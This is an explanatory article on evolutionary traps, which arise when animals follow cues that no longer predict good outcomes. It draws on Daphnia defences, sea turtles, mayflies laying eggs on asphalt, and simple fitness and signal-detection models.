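# Evolutionary traps: when adaptive responses to cues go wrong

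## What plastic responses, cues and traps are

An evolutionary trap occurs when a response that once served an organism well leads it to a worse option even though a better one is available. This happens when the cue an organism responds to no longer predicts the outcome it once did, usually because people have changed the environment quickly. Robertson and Hutto (2006), in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, give the example of sea turtles. Hatchlings leave the nest at night and crawl toward the light of the open horizon, which leads them to the sea on a dark coast. Where buildings light up the beachfront, they may crawl inland instead, where few survive.

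"Worse" and "better" refer here to fitness, an individual's expected contribution of surviving offspring to later generations. A response is adaptive if it raises fitness above what the alternatives would give. No animal can observe fitness when it chooses. A bird that picks a nest site in April cannot count the caterpillars of June, so it relies on something it can perceive in April, such as how green the leaves are. Biologists call this a cue, meaning anything an organism can detect and uses as a guide to conditions it cannot observe directly. A cue's reliability is the probability that it indicates the true condition, and simple mathematics can show how reliable a cue must be before following it is adaptive.

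### Plasticity in the water flea

Phenotypic plasticity is the ability of one genotype (one set of genes) to produce different behaviour, physiology or form in different conditions. Much of what biologists know about it comes from *Daphnia*, or water fleas, which are crustaceans a few millimetres long that live in ponds and lakes. *Daphnia* can reproduce without mating, so a researcher can raise genetically identical sisters in different water and attribute the differences between them to the water.

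Larvae of the phantom midge, *Chaoborus*, hunt young *Daphnia*. When these larvae are in the water, *Daphnia pulex* grows neckteeth. *Predator‐induced shape plasticity in Daphnia pulex* describes these as a swelling on the back of the head, which starts to form in the late embryo, and small spikes that grow on top of it in the early juvenile. According to *Endocrine regulation of predator-induced phenotypic plasticity*, neckteeth can raise survival by up to 45%. Such defences also have drawbacks, which an animal avoids by growing them only when it needs them.

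The water flea's cue is a kairomone, a chemical that predators cannot help releasing and that prey can use as a warning. Rozenberg, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Ontogenetic Sequence of Differential Gene Expression in Predator‐Induced Daphnia pulex*, put egg-carrying females of a single clone into clean water, water in which midge larvae had been eating *Daphnia*, or clean water with one laboratory-made kairomone compound. The young grew neckteeth in both the water from the larvae and the water with the added compound, and their gene activity was similar in both, so the compound can trigger the response without a midge present. Linda Weiss and colleagues had first identified the compounds in a 2018 study, and Ruhr-Universität Bochum reported that the animals in that study reacted to the manufactured chemicals as they did to real larvae.

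A reaction norm is the curve that shows which response a genotype gives at each value of a cue or environment, such as the size of a defence at each concentration of kairomone. A flat line means that the trait does not respond, and a steeper line means more plasticity, as *Genomics of Developmental Plasticity in Animals* explains. Some reaction norms have a jump. Honeybee larvae, for instance, become queens only if workers feed them large amounts of royal jelly. In *Daphnia*, the defence grows with the kairomone dose and then levels off, according to Nagano and Doi (2020) in *Ecological and evolutionary factors of intraspecific variation in inducible defenses*, and clones differ in how strongly they respond.

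According to *Plasticity as a developing trait*, natural selection tends to shape reaction norms to maximize expected fitness across environments. A reaction norm can be adaptive and still harm some of the individuals that have it, because it only has to be beneficial on average over the conditions in which it evolved. One water flea with useless neckteeth is therefore not evidence of a trap.

The wrong response can also be harmful as well as wasteful. Midge larvae prefer small prey, while fish hunt by sight and take large prey. Nagano and Doi report that water fleas (*Daphnia*) mature later and larger when they detect midge larvae, and earlier and smaller when they detect fish. A water flea that grew large in a pond full of fish would be easier for them to see.

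### Behaviour, learning and development

Plastic responses differ in how fast they start and how easily they stop. *Reflections on the Role of Differentiation Processes in Forming Behavioral Phenotypes* distinguishes immediate behavioural responses, in which the environment activates an existing network of nerves and muscles, from developmental ones, in which the environment affects how that network forms.

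Water fleas (*Daphnia*) show the immediate kind of response. Many spend the day in deep, dark water and rise at night to feed near the surface. *5α-cyprinol sulfate, a bile salt from fish, induces diel vertical migration* identifies the trigger for this daily movement as a chemical that their predators produce for digestion. A water flea that swims down unnecessarily loses some feeding time but can swim up again.

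Learning is a change in response that comes from experience. For example, a bird that vomits after eating a poisonous butterfly may refuse the next one. Through learning, an animal can correct a mistake if it survives and if the bad outcome follows soon enough for it to connect the two.

Developmental change, such as the growth of neckteeth, is slower and tends to last. *Daphnia cucullata* grows a helmet, an extension of the head, in response to kairomones. *Daphnia as an Emerging Epigenetic Model Organism* describes an experiment in which helmets shrank after researchers removed the kairomone. But mothers that had been exposed to the kairomone also bore helmeted young, even when the young had never been exposed to it themselves. The response lasted a generation longer than the cue, which is useful if predators tend to stay but a disadvantage if they have gone.

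### Defences with no predator present

If one molecule can trigger a defence, others might too. Hanazato (1992), in *Insecticide inducing helmet development in Daphnia ambigua*, exposed water fleas to the insecticide carbaryl from the last embryonic stage to the second juvenile stage. The fleas grew helmets, the same structure they grow in response to chemicals from predators. Dodson and Hanazato (1995) later found that carbaryl, predator odours and low oxygen strengthen one another's effects in complex ways, so the outcome in a polluted lake is hard to predict from any one of them.

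Carbaryl may not imitate a predator in the ordinary sense. The insecticide blocks the breakdown of acetylcholine, a chemical that carries messages between nerve cells, and Rozenberg and colleagues list acetylcholine among the substances involved in growing neckteeth. Carbaryl may well start the process somewhere beyond the sense organs, without the animal detecting anything that resembles a midge. Nagano and Doi nevertheless discuss such cases as traps. Hanazato's result shows a false alarm, but calling it a trap would also require knowing how much the helmet reduces fitness, which is hard to measure in an animal that the same chemical is poisoning.

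It is less clear whether city light traps water fleas. Tüzün, De Meester and Hölker (2025), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks under artificial light at night*, review studies in which fewer *Daphnia* rose toward the surface on lit nights and the animals stayed deeper. They expect the animals to get less food as a result, and count this among possible evolutionary traps. But staying deep may be the right response, since fish can hunt under a lamp. Maszczyk, Tałanda and colleagues (2021), in *Daphnia depth selection in gradients of light intensity from different artificial sources*, used a simulation to find the depths that would give a water flea the highest fitness under four kinds of street lamp, and compared them with where three clones went in laboratory water columns. The depths matched under white LEDs and high-pressure sodium lamps, but not under halogen and metal-halide lamps. The clones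 also responded differently from one another, so the claim that city light traps water fleas is too broad.

Light does not seem to trigger the bodily defences on its own. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Historical Exposure to Artificial Light at Night Shapes Daphnia Responses*, raised water fleas from three urban and three rural lakes in Wuhan, China, with and without night light for three generations. The light shortened the tail spines of clones from the dark rural lakes, which if anything leaves them less protected. These clones also had fewer offspring under the light from the second generation on. The sample was small, with one clone per lake. Li, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Light Pollution with Different Wavelengths at Night Interferes with Development, Reproduction*, found that night light strengthened the tail-spine response of *Daphnia magna* to fish kairomone,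 but in that experiment the kairomone was already in the water.

The opposite failure also occurs. In the experiments reported in *Plastic waste interferes with chemical communication in aquatic ecosystems*, plastic seems to have absorbed kairomone, a predator chemical, and *Daphnia longicephala* grew smaller defences than the amount of kairomone would normally induce. Natural cues can also have harmful effects when combined. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What the Dying are Saying to the Living*, exposed water fleas to an extract of crushed *Daphnia*, a sign that something is killing them. Extract from their own clone made them mature sooner, but a mixture from two clones suppressed growth and reproduction.

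### From nesting ducks to a general idea

The idea of a trap came from field biologists who studied where birds nest. Dwernychuk and Boag (1972) spent three years on the islands of Miquelon Lake in Alberta, where ducks nested among gulls. The gulls kept other egg-eating birds away, and Dwernychuk and Boag estimated that over 90% of the duck eggs would have hatched if the researchers had not disturbed the ducks by trapping them. The ducklings then died, mostly in their first week, and more died where there were more gulls. Survival fell to zero as the gull colony approached 500 pairs. Dwernychuk and Boag called this an ecological trap.

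For the next thirty years, "ecological trap" referred only to the choice of habitat. In *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002) pointed out that the same mechanism applies to other decisions. Animals also rely on cues to decide when to migrate, when to breed, whom to mate with and what to eat, and any of these cues can stop predicting the outcome. They called all such cases evolutionary traps and kept "ecological trap" for those that involve habitat. They also warned that a trapped population can die out if it falls below a critical size before it adapts. In 2023, Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues extended the term "evolutionary trap" to whole human societies.

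Schlaepfer and colleagues had in mind sudden changes made by humans. Robertson and Hutto agree that recent change is the most likely cause but do not require it. A trap that covers only a small part of a species' range puts little selection pressure on the population as a whole, so it may persist for a long time.

### What counts as a trap

Whether a habitat is a trap depends on its attractiveness as well as its quality. Suppose an animal can settle in habitat X or habitat Y. A habitat's quality is the fitness the animal would get there, and its attractiveness is how likely the animal is to choose it when both are available. Comparing the two habitats on both measures gives the following cases.

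| Case | Quality of X compared with Y | Attractiveness of X compared with Y |
|---|---|---|
| Merely poor habitat | Lower | Lower |
| Equal-preference trap | Lower | The same |
| Severe trap | Lower | Higher |
| Undervalued resource | Higher | Lower |

Animals live in habitat that is poor but not a trap because better places are full or stronger rivals drive them out. An undervalued resource is the opposite of a trap, a good option that animals avoid because its cues look bad.

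The broader term "mismatch" covers any difference between the conditions a response is suited to and the conditions that occur. Robertson and Blumstein (2019) treat traps as its most severe form. If a forest loses a fifth of its caterpillars but is still the best forest around, the birds that settle there are mismatched to some degree, because the same greenery now comes with less food. There is no trap, though, because they have picked the best option.

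The two kinds of trap in the table come from Robertson and Hutto. They expect severe traps to harm a population more, because these draw animals out of good habitat, whereas equal-preference traps catch only the animals that happen to settle in them.

They also describe three ways a trap can arise. In the first, the cue becomes stronger while quality stays the same. For example, a restoration project might plant shrubs in a poor area where a bird judges habitat by shrub density. If the new density matches that of good habitat, the bird will find the two equally attractive. If it is higher, the shrubs become a supernormal stimulus, an artificial or exaggerated stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural one, and the bird will prefer the worse place. In the second, quality falls while the cue stays the same. If foresters spray part of a wood against insects and the leaves stay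 as green as before, a bird that judges habitat by greenness will settle in the sprayed part as readily as in the rest. In the third, the cue becomes stronger and quality falls. Robertson and Hutto imagine a spray that kills the insects and also makes the leaves glisten, so that the worse part of the wood looks fresher.

In the worked examples, a fall in quality alone produces only an equal-preference trap, but this result depends on the birds' initial preferences. If the sprayed wood was already their first choice and is now worse than their second, they will still prefer it, and the trap is severe even though no cue has changed.

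### What it takes to show one

Robertson and Hutto set three criteria for showing that a trap exists: the animals must prefer one option or like both equally; a reasonable measure of fitness must differ between the options; and the option with lower fitness must be the one they prefer or like equally well. Few of the published cases they reviewed met all three.

Preference is the hardest part of a trap to demonstrate. Many researchers had inferred it from population density, which is poor evidence because dominant animals may have forced the others into the crowded habitat. The best evidence comes from experiments that offer animals both options at once. For field studies, Robertson and Hutto suggest looking at which habitat arriving migrants fill first, where dominant individuals live, which territories their owners return to, and which sites hold steady numbers in good and bad years. They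 recommend using several of these measures together, since each result has other possible explanations. Measuring predation on artificial nests cannot show a trap, because no bird has chosen the site.

Researchers have to measure fitness over the right part of the life cycle, ideally all of it. At Miquelon Lake, counting only hatched eggs would have made the gull islands look like excellent duck habitat, because the losses came in the week after hatching. The other requirement is a measure of preference, and Robertson and Hutto found none in the Miquelon Lake study. The case therefore does not meet their standard for an ecological trap, although the term was first used for it.

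## When following a cue pays

How reliable a cue must be to be worth following depends mostly on how well an organism would do without it. Where predators are around nearly every day, an animal can stay on guard all the time without trying to detect them. A cue becomes worth following when conditions vary enough that a fixed response would often be wrong.

### The reliability threshold

Suppose the environment is in state A with probability *p*, which is at least one half, and otherwise in state B. Each state has a response that suits it. An organism has fitness *M* if its response matches the state and a lower fitness, *m*, if it does not. A cue indicates the correct state with probability *r*, whichever state the environment is in.

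A fixed type always makes the response for A, so it matches with probability *p* and earns on average

*pM* + (1 − *p*)*m*.

A plastic type follows the cue, so it matches with probability *r*. It also pays a cost *c* for the sense organs, time and energy that this takes. It earns

*rM* + (1 − *r*)*m* − *c*.

The difference between the two is (*r* − *p*)(*M* − *m*) − *c*, so following the cue is better when

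*r* > *p* + *c*/(*M* − *m*).

With *p* = 0.7, *M* = 1, *m* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.05, the threshold is 0.7625. If the cue is right 90% of the time, the plastic type averages 0.87 and the fixed type 0.76.

A cue that is right 70% of the time would be worthless here, even if using it carried no fitness penalty. Out of 100 occasions, 30 are B, and the cue correctly indicates B on 21 of them. The other 70 are A, and the cue wrongly indicates B on 21 of those. An organism that detects the B cue therefore has only an even chance that B holds, and does no better by switching to B than by staying with A. A cue can thus stop being worth following while it is still right much more often than it is wrong. If *r* falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the plastic type earns 0.71, which is less than the fixed type earns.

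At *r* = 0.5 the cue carries no information, and the plastic type earns 0.55. If *r* falls to 0.4, it earns 0.47, so following the cue is worse than following a random one. This cue does carry information, because an organism that did the opposite of what it indicates would match the state 60% of the time. But an animal that cannot learn has no way to reverse its evolved response. Sea turtle hatchlings are in this position on a lit beachfront where the brightest light is inland. A hatchling that crawled in a random direction would probably have a better chance of reaching the sea than one that crawled toward the light.

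Plasticity also protects against some kinds of change, but it leaves an organism vulnerable if the cue becomes less reliable. If state A becomes rare, so that *p* falls from 0.7 to 0.3, and the cue stays 90% reliable, the plastic type still earns 0.87 while the fixed type drops to 0.44.

Part of that reliability depends on delay. *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XII. Temporal and spatial heterogeneity* describes this part as the correlation between the environment when an organism's form is determined and the environment when selection acts on it. The link can be indirect, as when cool weather signals fewer herbivores later in the year. Fawcett and Frankenhuis (2015), in *Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development*, point out that cues are typically more reliable the closer in time they are to the conditions they predict, which is a problem for any response that must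 be suited to conditions many years ahead.

In *The evolution of reversible plasticity in stable environments*, Walasek, Panchanathan and Frankenhuis (2025) model organisms that sample cues repeatedly as they grow. When one state has a probability of 70% or 90% and each cue is right only 55% of the time, the best policy is to develop for the common state and largely ignore the cues. The model assumes that organisms develop as if they knew how common each state is and how reliable the cues are. This assumption is reasonable if both have held steady for many generations, but it fails in a trap.

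### When one mistake costs more than the other

The threshold above treats both mistakes as equally harmful, which they rarely are. In *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024) describe a jellyfish that wastes energy if it flees from nothing but may die if it misses a predator. They compare a jellyfish that can sense a predator's touch with one that always swims briskly. Sensing is worthwhile when the energy saved by correctly staying put, minus the losses from missed predators, exceeds the burden of having the sensor. If both mistakes are equally harmful and the cue is equally reliable whether or not a predator is present, their condition reduces to the threshold above.

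If one kind of mistake is more harmful than another, an animal can benefit from a poor sensor by erring toward the less harmful kind. A jellyfish that flees at the slightest touch often flees from harmless contact, but it seldom fails to flee from a deadly threat. An animal's error rate is therefore a poor test of whether its response is adaptive.

### Tests with bugs, flies and jays

If *p* is close to 1, almost no cue is worth following, so plasticity should be rare where conditions hardly vary. Fawcett and Frankenhuis cite a study by Carroll and Corneli of soapberry bugs, whose males guard their mates. In Oklahoma the ratio of males to females varies unpredictably across generations, and males adjust their guarding to the ratio they have experienced. In Florida the ratio is more stable, and males guard a fixed amount. Florida males did not adjust their guarding even when the researchers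 exposed them to varying ratios in the laboratory.

Two populations can differ in many ways, so experiments that control the conditions are stronger evidence. Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009), in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, let fruit flies evolve for 30 generations while varying how reliable their experience was (roughly *r*) and how fixed the best action was (roughly *p*). Whether learning evolved depended on the combination of the two, as the threshold implies. In a further experiment lasting 40 generations, flies became better at learning about whichever cue was reliable in their environment, smell or colour.

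These results help explain why environmental change seems to select both for and against learning. Dunlap and Stephens (2016), in *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning*, resolve this old puzzle by splitting change into components. An animal gains from using cues when the best action changes often, but it gains less if the cues don't reliably indicate that action. Theorists have not always separated these components. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, compared models of learning and found that their definitions of change differ markedly.

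Dunlap and Stephens also argue that researchers should count opportunity costs, meaning whatever an animal gives up to learn. These belong in *c* in the formula, and raising *c* from 0.05 to 0.15 would increase the threshold from 0.76 to 0.89. In *An experimental analysis of receiver economics*, McLinn and Stephens gave captive blue jays a simple feeding problem and concluded that a signal's value depends on cost, reliability and uncertainty together.

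### Seed beetles with true and false information

In *The reliability of environmental cues shape learning and selection against deleterious alleles*, Caddy, Muñoz-Campos and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when animals receive accurate or inaccurate information just before a choice. The seed beetle *Callosobruchus maculatus* lays its eggs on beans. The larvae compete inside, so a female does best to choose beans without eggs. The researchers filled a dish with 35 mung beans that each carried two to four eggs of a competing species, plus about 35 clean beans in a small patch on the far side. A female had to pass the infested beans to reach the clean ones.

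About a minute before each run, the researchers added a cue to the small dish where the females waited. Some females got five clean beans, a true sign that clean beans were nearby. Others got five beans with more than ten eggs each, a false sign, since no bean in the arena carried more than four. A third group got no cue. Each female had five ten-minute runs, and the experiments produced 66,000 observations of 660 females.

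Females generally got better at finding the clean patch from run to run. Those that had received clean beans found it faster, improved faster and laid a larger share of their eggs there.

To see how these choices affected the offspring, the researchers compared inbred larvae, in which harmful recessive gene variants take effect, with outbred larvae, in which a healthy copy usually masks them. The variants reduced survival by 20% in beans without competitors and by 84% in beans with six. A mother that picks clean beans therefore shields weak larvae from selection. Caddy and colleagues combined the egg counts with the survival rates and estimated the total fitness cost of the variants at 48% with the true cue, 60% with the false cue and 64% with no cue, so by this measure the false cue was no worse than none. The difference between the true cue and no cue was statistically significant, but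 the difference between the true and false cues narrowly missed significance.

If reliable cues weaken selection in this way, populations that have long had them may build up harmful variants. Caddy and colleagues fitted an existing population model to their data, and it predicted this outcome. If the cues then failed, such a population would be harmed both by its bad choices and by the variants whose effects its good choices had hidden.

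The design has a weakness as a test of reliability because it used only one kind of arena, where clean beans were always the true cue and heavily infested beans always the false one. Females may have searched harder simply because they had just met good beans, whether or not more lay ahead. A second arena without clean beans would have separated this explanation from an effect of reliability. Caddy and colleagues present the result mainly as a proof of principle, and think they probably overestimated the disadvantage of relying on learning where information is missing, because their females always met the infested beans first.

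### When a whole generation is misled together

The averages used so far apply when each individual meets its own conditions, so that a cue misleads some and not others. But often a whole generation shares the same cue and the same season. Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2013), in *When Unreliable Cues Are Good Enough*, give the example of butterflies that set their wing colour by day length, with darker wings for cooler times of year. In an unseasonably cool summer, all of them develop wings that are too light for the weather.

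Fitness multiplies across generations, so the right measure in such cases is the geometric mean, which gives bad generations more weight than an ordinary average does. A lineage that alternately doubles and shrinks to a quarter of its size has an average growth factor of 1.125 per generation, yet it halves every two generations.

The earlier example can also include a generalist, whose intermediate form earns 0.70 in either state. In this version, the cue is right 80% of the time.

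| Type | Average fitness | Geometric mean if each generation shares one state and one cue |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Fixed (always A) | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Generalist | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The plastic type has the highest average, but the generalist does best in the long run. The cue would have to be right about 83% of the time for the plastic type to overtake it.

Draghi (2023), in *Bet-hedging via dispersal aids the evolution of plastic responses to unreliable cues*, analyses a case with two equally common environments that favour opposite traits. A full plastic response beats an intermediate generalist only if cue reliability, *r*, exceeds 0.75. Draghi notes that 0.5 is enough in models where individuals err independently. Shared errors explain only part of this difference. In Draghi's model, doubling a small mismatch between trait and optimum more than doubles the harm, which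 favours the intermediate generalist even when individuals err independently, at least if selection is weak.

An organism can reduce the risk by responding only partly to a cue. In Draghi's model, the best response is a fraction 2(*r* − 0.5) of the full one, where *r* is the probability that the cue is right. If a cue is right 70% of the time, the best response is therefore 40% of the full one. Dispersal also reduces the risk, because relatives in different places do not all fail together.

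Errors can even be useful when they differ among individuals. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues consider desert plants that live for one year and die without offspring in a drought. Drought follows 20% of seasons with good early rain and 60% of seasons with poor early rain. The lineage does best if 80% of seeds germinate after good early rain and 40% after poor early rain, while the rest stay dormant for a later year. Spreading risk over different outcomes in this way is called bet-hedging.

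Desert rain is patchy, however. Suppose that 20% of seeds get little rain in a good season and 40% get plenty in a poor one. If every seed germinates when its own spot is wet, the lineage achieves exactly the best proportions. The errors of individual seeds act as a hedge for the lineage. A biologist who looked only at single seeds would think the cue was poor, because a third of the seeds that germinate run into drought, and half of the dormant ones would have escaped it.

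### How strong a cue must be

Most cues vary in strength, and the ranges produced by good and bad things overlap. *Signal detection models as contextual bandits* gives the example of a rustle in the leaves, which may come from the wind or a predator. Signal detection theory is the mathematics of deciding how strong a cue should be before an animal responds to it.

Suppose an animal meets an item with cue strength *x* and can approach it or leave it alone. Approaching a good item brings a benefit, and approaching a bad one brings a cost. The animal should approach when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

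P(good given *x*) × benefit > P(bad given *x*) × cost.

By Bayes' rule, the probability that an item is good given *x* is proportional to how common good items are, multiplied by how often they produce a cue of strength *x*. The same holds for bad items. Substituting and rearranging gives

P(*x* given good) / P(*x* given bad) > (P(bad) × cost) / (P(good) × benefit).

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better *x* fits a good item than a bad one. The right side is how strong the evidence should be before the animal responds, and it rises when bad items are common or harmful.

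Suppose good and bad items are equally common, and cue strength *x* is normally distributed with a mean of 2 for good items, a mean of 0 for bad items, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The likelihood ratio of good to bad is *e*^(2*x* − 2). If the benefit of approaching a good item equals the cost of approaching a bad one, the animal should approach when this ratio exceeds 1, which happens when *x* exceeds 1. If the benefit is four times the cost, the ratio only has to exceed 0.25, and the cut-off for *x* falls to 0.31.

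Now add a harmful novel item whose cue strength has mean 2.5 and standard deviation 1. The animal keeps its old cut-off.

| Stakes | Cut-off | Good items approached | Bad items approached | Harmful novel items approached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost four times benefit | 1.69 | 62% | 5% | 79% |
| Equal | 1.00 | 84% | 16% | 93% |
| Benefit four times cost | 0.31 | 95% | 38% | 99% |

In every row the animal approaches the harmful novel item more often than the good ones, because the item is a supernormal stimulus. Even a cautious animal, which evolved where mistakes were very harmful, approaches the harmful item 79% of the time, and it misses more than a third of the good ones. The rule suited the old mixture of items.

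### Hunger and the option of ignoring

The cut-off should also change with an animal's hunger, because a meal is worth more to it when it is starving than when it is fat. *Predicting behavioural responses to novel organisms* (Trimmer, Ehlman and Sih, 2017) models prey that in each period either feed and gain a unit of energy or hide and lose one. Under the paper's standard settings, predators are present 10% of the time, and an animal dies at zero units and reproduces at ten, which uses up six of them. The best rule is to keep feeding when hungry unless the sign of danger is strong, and to hide more readily when well fed.

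Trimmer and colleagues then added a harmless newcomer that looks like a predator, such as an ecotourist. The prey hide unnecessarily, run low on energy, and have to feed when real predators may be near. More of them die, although the newcomer kills nothing and no prey starve. Reproduction can suffer even more than survival, because prey seldom build up the reserves they need to breed. In one example where the newcomer was abundant, expected reproductive success fell by about 75%. It was still down by more than 60% after the prey's rules had fully adjusted to the new conditions, because the prey were no better at telling newcomers from predators.

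The model also predicts that prey lose more if they could once easily tell safe animals from dangerous ones. These prey had good reason to trust the signs of danger, so they hide more often when a harmless animal shows the same signs. If the newcomers also kill half the predators, then under some conditions the prey live longer but leave fewer offspring. A field study that measured only survival would then find an improvement.

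Hunger probably isn't the only internal state that matters. *Physically stressed bees expect less reward in an active choice judgement bias* applies the same theory to foraging bees, with an internal boundary between cues treated as signs of high reward and those treated as signs of low reward.

These models allow an animal only to approach or avoid an item, but it can also ignore it. In *Enhancing the ecological realism of evolutionary mismatch theory*, Pollack, Munson and colleagues (2022) extend signal detection theory to three options: approach, avoid or ignore. They use the extra option to distinguish severe traps from moderate ones. The size of the error should matter, since an animal that ignores something it ought to avoid is usually better off than one that approaches it. Suppose the animal in the example above avoids items with a cue strength below 0, approaches those above 2 and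 ignores the rest. It would approach the harmful novel item 69% of the time and ignore it 30% of the time. A model with only two options would have to count ignoring as either approach or avoidance.

### When the payoff depends on what others do

When animals compete, the payoff for a response depends on how many others respond in the same way, as well as on the state of the world. In *Rapid environmental change in games*, Trimmer, Barrett and colleagues (2019) examine this with the hawk-dove game, in which two animals contest a resource of value *V*. A "hawk" fights and a "dove" gives way. A hawk takes the whole resource from a dove, two doves each get half on average, and two hawks fight at a cost *C*. When *C* is larger than *V*, the stable share of hawk behaviour is *V*/*C*.

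With *V* = 1 and *C* = 2, half of all behaviour is hawkish and everyone earns 0.25 on average. What happens if the resource suddenly loses half its value depends on how the population came to be half hawkish:

- If half the animals are hawks by birth, hawks now earn −0.125 and doves 0.125.
- If every animal chooses at random each time, all earn 0 on average.
- If animals adjust to the value they perceive, they play hawk only 25% of the time and earn 0.1875.

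Plasticity helps here, but it hurts when the resource improves. If *V* rises to 1.5, animals that adjust play hawk 75% of the time, and the extra fights reduce their average payoff to 0.1875, less than before the improvement. A population that stayed half hawkish would average 0.5.

Each animal in this case has judged the resource correctly from its cues, and none could do better by changing only its own behaviour. At least among animals that compete, a fall in fitness after a plastic response is therefore not enough to show a trap.

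### Where a new stimulus falls

The harmful item's mean cue strength of 2.5 in the signal detection example was an assumption. If the mean had been −1, an animal with a cut-off of 1 would have approached the item about 2% of the time, and there would be no trap. The theory does not predict the mean cue strength of a real object that the species has never met.

Animals can misjudge a thing partly because they use some of its features and disregard others. Draghi illustrates this with two signals, *x* and *y*, that vary uniformly and independently between 0 and 1, where the best response depends on which is larger. An organism that perceives only *x* can be right at most 75% of the time. Measuring *x* more precisely would not raise that limit, because the organism would still lack *y*. A new object may resemble a familiar one in *x* but differ completely in *y*. Draghi cites a snail that grows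 defences that have drawbacks, both near sunfish that eat snails and near fish that do not.

Trimmer and colleagues' model of harmless newcomers puts all signs of danger on a single scale. They note that real prey might come to tell a newcomer from a predator using another sense, such as smell. Some stimuli, perhaps including the insecticide that makes water fleas grow helmets, may not fit on the scale.

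Researchers can find out where a new stimulus falls by presenting it to animals and recording their responses, but those responses are what they wanted to predict. The models are more useful for comparisons that do not require the exact position, such as whether a hungry animal will take more risks than a well-fed one around the same stimulus.

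## Water insects, reef fish and artificial light

Researchers have tested in detail how insects that breed in water respond to new objects. These insects find ponds and streams mainly by the horizontally polarized light that water reflects, which a camera with a polarizing filter can measure. Roads, windows and solar panels also reflect horizontally polarized light.

### Polarized light as a sign of water

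Light is a wave that vibrates at right angles to its direction of travel. Direct sunlight is unpolarized, which means it vibrates in all of these directions equally. A smooth, level surface reflects horizontal vibrations most strongly, so light that glances off a pond is partly horizontally polarized. The degree of polarization runs from 0% for unpolarized light to 100% for light that vibrates along a single line. Reflected light is most polarized at the Brewster angle, which is about 53° for water and 57.5° for asphalt. This angle is measured from the vertical, and its tangent equals the material's refractive index.

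For most of evolutionary history, hardly anything on land except water produced this signal strongly, so the cue was almost perfectly reliable. Robertson, Keddy-Hector and colleagues (2018) report in *Susceptibility to ecological traps is similar among closely related taxa* that light from natural waters is roughly 30% to 80% polarized, and that all known insects that need fresh water to survive or breed have eyes that can detect this polarization.

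Light coming from water is less than 100% polarized because some of it has been below the surface. This light scatters off the bottom or floating particles, and refraction polarizes it vertically as it leaves the water, which offsets part of the horizontal polarization of the light reflected at the surface. Ripples also vary the direction of polarization by tilting the surface. A smooth, dark solid has no ripples and absorbs the light that enters it, leaving only the light reflected at its surface. Light from glass buildings, car bodies and solar panels is commonly at least 95% polarized.

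### Mayflies on a dry road

Female mayflies normally lay their eggs on water, but near Budapest, mayflies from a mountain creek swarmed every year above an asphalt road and laid eggs on it. Some entomologists thought the road was just a landmark for the swarm, and others thought wet asphalt shone like water. Neither idea explained why females also laid eggs on dry asphalt.

For *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998) laid test sheets of one by two metres on the road and changed their order at random. They counted the mayflies that landed on a patch ten centimetres square in 30 seconds. In 14 such counts on one evening, a single species landed 530 times on shiny black plastic, 10 times on shiny white plastic and 4 times on aluminium foil. The results from different evenings fit the polarization they measured.

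| Surface | Degree of polarization | Response of the mayflies |
|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 55% | Mass landings and egg-laying |
| Dry asphalt | 31% | Swarming and egg-laying, mostly on dark, smooth patches |
| Slightly shiny black cloth | 15% | A few landings |
| Matt black cloth | 9% | Almost none |
| Shiny white plastic | 8% | Almost none |
| Matt white cloth, aluminium foil | 3% | Almost none |

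Other explanations fit the results poorly. The matt black cloth was about as dark as the black plastic, so darkness was not the cue. The brightest surfaces attracted almost nothing. The black and white plastic were the same material, so they presumably smelled alike, and the sheets did not differ in temperature. When the researchers held the black plastic upright, so that the light it reflected was no longer horizontally polarized, the mayflies did not swarm at it.

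These experiments identify the cue, but they do not show that mayflies prefer the road to the creek, because none of the test surfaces was water. Swarms formed over both the road and the stretches of creek open to the sky. Kriska and colleagues argue that asphalt can be a supernormal stimulus, partly because the road's polarization was almost uniformly horizontal, while the creek's varied from one spot to the next. However, the dry road's polarization, at 31%, was only just within the range of natural water. The road also had advantages unrelated to polarization. Much of the creek ran under trees, and mayflies mate under open sky. The warm asphalt also kept them active for about 15 minutes longer.

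Kriska and colleagues state that eggs laid on asphalt die. They did not follow the eggs, but the inference is safe because the young develop in water. A female carries 6,000 to 9,000 eggs in one packet, so she can lose all her offspring through a single mistake.

### Flies and unnaturally strong polarization

Robertson and colleagues tested whether insects' attraction to polarized light keeps rising beyond the degree of polarization that water can produce. They set out oil-filled trays in five shades beside five tributaries of the Hudson River in New York State. Light reflected from the white trays was 16% polarized, which is typical of land. The figures for two grey shades were 28% and 51%, similar to natural water, and those for dark grey and black were 87% and 99%. Rows of trays stood 5, 10 and 50 metres from the bank. They trapped insects three times at each site, for two hours around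 sunset, and moved the trays every 20 minutes so that no shade always had the best position.

Robertson and colleagues caught 6,720 flies that breed in water. Seven families were common enough to analyse, including non-biting midges, black flies and dance flies, and all seven were most attracted to the unnaturally strong polarization of the two darkest shades. The researchers think this preference is a by-product of selection within the natural range of polarization. Favouring the stronger signal works well as long as every strong signal comes from water.

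Distance from the stream affected how some families responded, but with no common pattern. Sand flies and humpbacked flies responded the same way at every distance, while non-biting midges showed the steepest response at 10 metres. For black flies, the paper's results and discussion give opposite directions for the effect. Biting midges and long-legged flies seemed to avoid the strongest polarization at 10 metres. Natural selection could produce such avoidance if artificial surfaces killed enough flies. Robertson and colleagues doubt this explanation, because the sites were rural and an evolved aversion should not depend on distance from water.

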